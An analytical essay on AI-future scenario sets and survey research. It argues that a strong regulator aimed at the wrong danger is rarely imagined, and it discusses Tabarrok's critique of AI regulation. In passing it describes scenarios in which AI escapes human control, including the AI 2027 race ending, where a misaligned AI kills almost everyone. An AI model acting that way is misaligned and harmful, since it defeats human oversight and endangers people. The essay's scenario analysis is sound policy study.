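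RAND's "Authoritarian Advantage" is mainly about hostile power. China uses AGI to expand its influence and sells surveillance technology abroad. Authoritarian governments use such systems to control information and to repress chosen dissidents with near-perfect accuracy. These governments aim very well by their own standards, and moving their inspectors to another hazard would not protect the dissidents.

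The United States in the same story is a partial case of capable but misaimed governance. The country suffers from disinformation, unemployment and unrest, but its government tries to end the country's dependence on Chinese manufacturing. Its trade barriers raise costs, slow growth and damage relations with allies, which adds to the main problems at home without addressing them. The case is only partial because these are trade measures rather than AI rules, and because the government is already short of resources.

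In "The Corked Bottle", an AI accident, perhaps one that damages critical infrastructure, leads to a treaty that limits AGI development and opens data centres to international monitors. The treaty has a sensible aim but is poorly enforced. The United States and China sign it but secretly continue their work, and the monitors cannot properly check whether they comply.

Yet Pavel and colleagues assume that the treaty keeps AGI away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Since it restrains these outsiders much better than its own most powerful members, a single score for its capacity would be misleading.

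CFG's "Hot War" is the hardest story to classify. The American government brings the three leading AI companies into a secret military project, and China builds its own. Both neglect safety because they fear falling behind. After Chinese troops land in Taiwan, largely automated command systems order retaliation within seconds. The governments inflict the harm themselves, so they count as hostile under the rule. Another coder could argue that they were trying to protect their citizens but guarded against the wrong danger, defeat instead of escalation. That would make "Hot War" a second clear case of capable but misaimed governance.

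The race ending of *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 story by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is outside the sample but would probably be a clear case of capable but misaimed governance. A committee of officials and company leaders sees evidence that the leading AI system is misaligned. It has the power to stop using the system but gives priority to the race because a Chinese rival is close behind, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. Unlike Belmar's regulator, the committee knows about the decisive hazard and accepts the risk.

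Barnett and Scher's paper on avoiding extinction also considers a race. Its four trajectories are an internationally coordinated halt, an American national project, light regulation much like today's, and a world where countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI. They find only the halt acceptably safe. Judged by their goal of avoiding extinction, a national project could be capable but misaimed even if it won the race.

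### How the count changes with the objective

The next table applies the same rule to the same 27 stories, but with an objective fixed in advance.

| Reference objective | Clear | Partial |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent the main harm in each story | 1 | 7 |
| Prevent mass-casualty misuse | 0 | 2 |
| Keep AI systems under human control | 0 | 4 |
| Keep power from becoming concentrated | 1 | 5 |

If the objective is to prevent mass-casualty misuse, most of the earlier cases no longer count as misaimed. The pact in "Unstable Pause" and the access controls in the UK's "Take-Off" both have the right target. The ban on open models in "Silicon Blackmail" might also be a sensible precaution.

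The two partial cases are the endings of CFG's "Take-off", because the virus attack comes before both. Before the attack, the American and Chinese governments used their considerable power to support their leading AI companies and compete with each other. UnboundAI, the Chinese company that made Sage Medium, consulted EU policymakers before releasing it, and the release reflected a shared preference for openness over American dominance. But Europe had also started an international biosecurity effort, and the laboratory that made the virus was outside the main oversight systems, so governance failed partly because its reach was limited.

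If the objective is human control of AI, the partial cases of capable but misaimed governance are "Knife Edge", the UK's "Take-Off", "Unstable Pause" and "Loss of Control". None is a clear case, because the harm is still to come in the first three, and "Loss of Control" does not connect the harm to the governments' other priorities.

Some of the most optimistic scenarios are classified differently under the last objective, preventing concentrated power. In RAND's "The New '90s", the American government takes direct control of AI development, keeps rivals more than a year behind and decides who may use the most advanced systems. Pavel and colleagues present this as a future that strengthens the United States, but someone who fears concentrated power would see a very capable government creating the danger it should prevent. "Licensed Utopia" also becomes a partial case, because its strict licences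 leave a few companies with the most advanced AI. The other partial cases are both UK scenarios from the first count's 2026 row and the website's "The Agent Economy", while "Silicon Blackmail" remains a clear case.

A team that wants to test its plans against mass-casualty misuse would therefore find no clear example of Belmar among the 27 stories. The closest is the virus attack in CFG's "Take-off", but the team would have to add a regulator that could have stopped Sage Medium's release but was working on something else.

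## Why scenario builders treat more regulation as safer

Few published scenarios show a strong governance regime working on the wrong problem. In CFG's case, this is partly because it defined its governance factor to cover only agreements meant to make AI safer.

### A safety agreement by definition

CFG named this factor "Multilateral AI Safety Agreement". The answer is yes if at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, set up a binding framework that restricts the development of AI models above a threshold of computing power, risk or capability. The framework can ban such development or allow it only in designated international companies.

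Suppose 150 countries sign a strict treaty against faked images of politicians and send inspectors to every AI company. The treaty controls what people do with models but not their development, so the answer to whether development is restricted is no, as it would be without any treaty. CFG expects an international treaty to "help align incentives, prevent reckless acceleration, and ensure safer development", so it assumed the benefit before anyone wrote a scenario.

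The definition can still misclassify some agreements. For example, an agreement that restricted only models trained with huge amounts of computing power would count as a yes even if small models did all the damage.

CFG's stories are also more varied than its factor. In "Unstable Pause", a partial case of capable but misaimed governance, the United States and China limit the public release of models but let internal development continue. Taken literally, the factor's definition excludes this pact because it has too few parties and does not restrict development. The writers could still imagine such a pact once they were working through events.

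CFG makes similar assumptions in its reasons for other factors. It says a clear front-runner would make it easier for governments to intervene, and lists this alongside the extra time the leader would have for safety research. It also expects a public backlash to make a safety agreement more likely. But if 70 per cent of citizens wanted to shut down AI because they feared for their jobs, politicians might respond with a law about jobs instead of a safety agreement.

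CFG does not treat all state power as safe. It warns that a race between American and Chinese government projects could lead developers to cut corners on safety, but it classifies that harm under rivalry.

### What the UK cooperation axis measures

The Government Office for Science has no axis for regulation in its 2026 scenarios, so the nearest equivalent is global cooperation. At the low end of that axis, rivalry over powerful and militarised AI leads to conflict and disrupts supply chains. At the high end, countries still compete but "agree on shared AI governance standards". The Office does not specify in its description of the axis what those standards cover.

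In "Augmented Growth", the story with the highest score, dangerous incidents push the EU, Britain and other allies to cooperate, and they agree on international safety standards for the most capable systems. The axis does not specify safety as the aim, so it would also have allowed a story in which the same allies agreed on copyright standards and overlooked dangerous models.

| Story | Cooperation | Security |
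|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 3 | 4 |
| Open Frontier | 2 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 5 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 1 | 4 |
| Take-Off | Low | Low |

"Security" here means that AI systems stay under control and that malicious use is limited. None of the five stories combines high cooperation with low security, but only "Augmented Growth" scores above 3 for cooperation, and one story cannot establish a pattern. In "Transformation Economy", technical research makes AI systems fairly safe while countries barely cooperate, which shows that the office does not consider cooperation necessary for security.

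The office wrote "Augmented Growth" partly to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. That may be why its good outcomes appear together, since a team that wants one hopeful story will naturally include useful standards in it.

### Scenarios without the user's own policy

The UK scenarios are policy-free so that departments can test their own policies against them. British regulation therefore appears only as a possible remedy. The Government Office for Science warns that AI could cause serious, potentially existential harm "without government intervention", and says that better futures are possible "with the right intervention". The second phrase implies that a government can choose the wrong intervention, but no story shows Britain doing so. Officials who use the scenarios could plausibly come to see intervention as the safe choice, though nobody has shown that they do.

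A policy-free scenario could still describe an existing regulator's priorities, as the earlier two-by-two did for Belmar. The rule also cannot explain the pattern in other sets. For example, CFG's stories include many actions by the EU, even though EU policymakers are among the intended readers.

### Whether sponsors avoid stories of their own failure

A government might plausibly dislike paying for a scenario in which it guards against the wrong danger, because its officials would have to circulate a document that criticised their own priorities and that opponents could quote. The evidence for this is thin. Neither CFG nor the Government Office for Science mentions a sponsor who objected to such a scenario when describing its methods. The policy-free rule would have kept a British regulator focused on the wrong danger out of the UK scenario sets anyway, so the absence of one does not show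 that anyone found the idea awkward.

If sponsors were the main obstacle, RAND's scenarios on AGI and world power should contain more of these failures, because RAND paid for that work itself. Only one of the six stories in the earlier count shows such a failure, and only in part. Six stories are too few for a firm conclusion, and RAND does much of its other work for the American government, so its researchers could have avoided offending a client without being asked.

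### Concern about AI and support for regulation

People who worry about AI tend to want more regulation of it, and scenario builders may also share this tendency. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026. Overall, 65 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and only 8 per cent thought it had done too much.

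| Expected effect of AI on the United States over ten years | Share who think the government has done too little |
|---|---|
| Very negative | 83% |
| Equally positive and negative | 57% |
| Very positive | 43% |

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) measured the link more closely with a 2023 American survey. They averaged each person's answers about four risks, from personal harm to human extinction. This score correlated at 0.60 with support for slowing AI development and at 0.64 with support for banning some advanced AI. Perceived risk remained the strongest predictor after they allowed for age, sex, income, politics and trust. People who trusted the government to regulate AI were also more likely to support both policies.

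The link exists outside the United States too. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated their agreement that AI requires regulation on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity, with other characteristics held equal. People in the middle scored 0.21 points lower than those who saw mainly opportunity, so support for regulation did not rise steadily with perceived risk.

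Lundgren and Tallberg also separated the purpose of regulation from its other features. They showed people pairs of proposals that differed in three ways: whether the rules would strengthen safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write them, and whether they would be national or international. People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, an effect about four times as large as that of either other feature.

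So the public does care about aim, but people on average still rated proposals to strengthen innovation above the midpoint of the scale, which suggests that many support regulating AI even for the purpose they like less. "Safety" also meant protection from AI harms in general, so it would have included both Arden's inspections for pathogen risks and Belmar's checks for faked images.

A regulator can tackle a different danger from the one that worries people most. In October 2026, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) led with the finding that eight in ten Americans wanted their government to prioritise both protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that most people also rated limiting environmental damage and growing the economy as highly important.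 About half rated promoting innovation that highly, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China. A government could respond to public concern with a strong law on jobs and do nothing about losing control of AI.

Many people who want more regulation doubt that it will work. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that in February 2026, 67 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Among Democrats, the figure had risen from 54 per cent in 2024 to 74 per cent. In the Annenberg survey, 77 per cent of Democrats thought the government had done too little. If both figures are accurate, at least 51 per cent of Democrats hold both views, since 77 + 74 − 100 = 51. It is unclear from the word "effectively" whether they expect weak regulators or regulators with the wrong priorities.

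*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that support for legal requirements depended heavily on whether people judged existing EU rules adequate, and that ideology had little direct effect. This suggests that one reason people ask for more regulation is that they think the present rules fall short.

All these surveys sampled the general public. Scenario builders know more about AI than most respondents, and nobody asked them the same questions. CFG's choice of reviewers gives a little direct evidence about scenario builders. CFG consulted 20 experts from academia, civil society and government, and excluded people with direct industry affiliations to keep the work independent of commercial interests. This was sensible, but it may also have excluded some people who would have insisted that regulation can do harm.

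### Tabarrok's objection and the replies

In his 2024 post *AI regulation is unsafe*, Maxwell Tabarrok argues that concern about AI safety should not lead people to support government control. Politicians need votes at home in the next election, while most victims of a global catastrophe would live abroad or in the future. He therefore expects governments to neglect such risks and favour military strength and well-organised interest groups.

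One of his examples comes from a 2023 Senate hearing. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted a warning by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have had in mind the effect on jobs, which was the senator's own biggest nightmare, so a warning about extinction became an argument for dealing with job losses.

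Tabarrok also points to nuclear technology, where governments restricted civilian use while building weapons that could destroy civilisation. His third example is the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law that requires environmental reviews of projects. Environmental campaigners won it in the 1970s, and Tabarrok argues that it now obstructs solar and wind farms while exempting some oil and gas projects. In this example, the aim of regulation got worse over time. But environmental regulation also includes successes, such as bans on leaded petrol, and he would have to show that the failures are a better guide to AI.

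One commenter replied that companies have even worse incentives, because they care only about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that a retiring farmer has a reason not to exhaust the soil, because that would lower the price of the farm, while a politician about to leave office has nothing comparable to sell. The commenter objected that if politicians followed only self-interest, democracy could not work at all. The farmer example also doesn't fully apply to AI, because a company's share price reflects future profits but need not reflect harm to people who will never be customers or win compensation.

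Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, defended regulation in the same discussion but said he would not shout "More regulation of AI!" through a megaphone. He wants specific rules, ranging from requiring developers to tell the public what their internal systems can do and why they think them safe, to moving all AGI research into a single United Nations project. He fears that the rules politicians prefer, which rely on testing models and fixing the faults found, could end up exempting the largest companies. He left OpenAI partly because he was disillusioned about this.

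Kokotajlo was also one of CFG's 20 reviewers, so at least one person who is deeply worried about AI and helped with a leading scenario set distinguishes the amount of regulation from its target. This is evidence against the idea that concern about AI keeps scenario builders from seeing the difference. Some may understand it and still choose a simpler factor for their chart.

### How three camps connect risk to regulation

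Whether more regulation seems safer also depends on which danger a person has in mind. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three influential camps by studying one text from each. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), represents people worried about human extinction. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen, represents accelerationists, who want faster technological progress. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents scholars critical of AI's present effects.

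| Text | Main danger | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Superintelligent AI wipes out or disempowers humanity | An international "off switch" and strict limits on development |
| Andreessen | Fear and regulation lead to stagnation | Free markets and faster building |
| DAIR | AI deepens existing inequality | Communities help direct research and can refuse harmful systems |

On a scale from weak to strong regulation, MIRI's proposal would be close to the strong end and Andreessen's at the weak end. DAIR's would be hard to place. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe the critical camp as favouring regulation and connect it with the EU's AI Act, but some of the camp's members doubt that reform can work. Even those who support strict rules might want inspectors to look for racial bias, while MIRI would want them to stop the training of dangerous models. Both sides could support creating the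 same powerful regulator and then object to what it targets.

Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three texts treat the future as largely fixed unless people adopt the author's remedy. A scenario builder with the same outlook could easily draw an axis from "remedy absent" to "remedy adopted" and leave out the possibility of a powerful but mistaken remedy. This link to scenario builders is an inference, because Oldenburg and Papyshev did not study scenario builders. They also do not explain how the camps' ideas reach policymakers, and one text cannot represent everyone in a camp.

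### The case for treating more regulation as safer

If present rules are weak enough, almost any increase in capacity will help. One commenter on Tabarrok's post noted that a person can distrust heavy government involvement in new technology and still want more AI regulation than exists now. In the product formula, more capacity removes more risk as long as the regulator spends any effort on the decisive hazard. The exception is a rule that takes developers' staff away from useful work, as in 1a3orn's story about Alice.

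The argument for more regulation weakens as rules accumulate. If governments would tighten AI regulation anyway as systems became more powerful, campaigning for more would change little, and campaigners would do better to improve what it targets.

A government can also build a regulator first and correct its aim later. Suppose a new regulator takes four years to grow steadily from nothing to a capacity of 0.9. It could start now with Belmar's priorities, spending 0.1 of its effort on the decisive hazard, and later switch to Arden's 0.8. Or legislators could spend two years agreeing on the aim and then start a regulator with Arden's priorities. The table shows the average share of the risk that each plan removes over ten years, assuming the danger is the same every year.

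| Plan | Average risk removed |
|---|---|
| Start now, correct the aim after 4 years | 45% |
| Start now, correct the aim after 6 years | 32% |
| Start now, correct the aim after 8 years | 20% |
| Start now, never correct the aim | 7% |
| Agree on the aim for 2 years, then start | 43% |
| Agree on the aim for 4 years, then start | 29% |

Starting now beats a two-year delay only if the government corrects the aim within about 4.3 years. If agreement would take four years instead of two, the government has about 6.6 years. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the argument depends on how quickly a regulator's priorities can change. Tabarrok's example of environmental law suggests that those priorities can stay wrong for decades. If the early rules also pulled developers away from pathogen testing, the government would have less time to correct the aim.

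Some powers make a correction more likely. Kokotajlo's reporting requirements would show officials what AI systems can do before anyone has decided which danger matters most. The advice to build capacity first is strong for such powers, because the capacity helps the government choose an aim. It is weaker for a licensing test that covers only faked images.

The other reason to keep a single scale is simplicity, but people can handle purpose as a separate feature. Lundgren and Tallberg limited their proposals to three features with two options each to keep the comparison manageable, and ordinary respondents in seven countries chose among them.

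A government can accept all of these arguments and build its regulator now. It would still need a scenario in which the regulator has the wrong aim, to test whether its plan for correcting the aim would work.

### Regulation as a brake on growth

Some people assume the opposite, that more regulation means less growth. Andreessen argues in his manifesto that everything good comes from growth, and he treats regulators as obstacles. Oldenburg and Papyshev read a 2025 American executive order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, as similarly treating regulation as a potential hindrance to American dominance.

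This assumption also merges capacity with aim. Two equally powerful regulators of medical AI could use their power differently. One might test diagnostic software and publish the results, so hospitals know which products to trust and buy more of them. The other might make every developer file the same forms with six offices. An economist who knew only that both were rated "strong" could not tell which would slow the industry. In their survey, Lundgren and Tallberg treated innovation as a possible purpose of regulation, but a scale from regulation to growth cannot represent that purpose.

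The UK scenarios avoid the assumption better than the manifesto does. In "Slow Burn", legal constraints are one reason businesses give AI little autonomy, and the economic gains are small. In "Augmented Growth", legal limits also help keep humans involved in most tasks, yet the economy booms. AI is more capable in the second scenario, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the law, but the writers did not treat legal limits and growth as opposites.

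Matthew Barnett, another commenter on Tabarrok's post, made a more careful argument for speed, based on lives instead of income. He noted that about 0.7 per cent of people died each year before the COVID-19 pandemic. If AGI could prevent most of those deaths, a one-year pause would mean that roughly 0.7 per cent of the people now alive die when they could have been saved. For someone who cares mainly about present people, the pause is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points.

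Kokotajlo accepted that threshold for people with those priorities. He thought a pause close to the arrival of AGI would improve the odds of a good outcome by at least ten percentage points. Barnett thought a pause might meet the threshold but doubted the explanations he had seen of how it would help. He put the chance of catastrophe at not much more than 10 per cent, which leaves little room for an improvement that large.

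Their calculation works for a pause, which delays everything at once, but not for a rule that blocks models from helping with pathogens and leaves medical research alone, because such a rule might prevent a catastrophe without delaying any cures. A badly aimed rule could slow medical research for a year and do nothing about pathogens.
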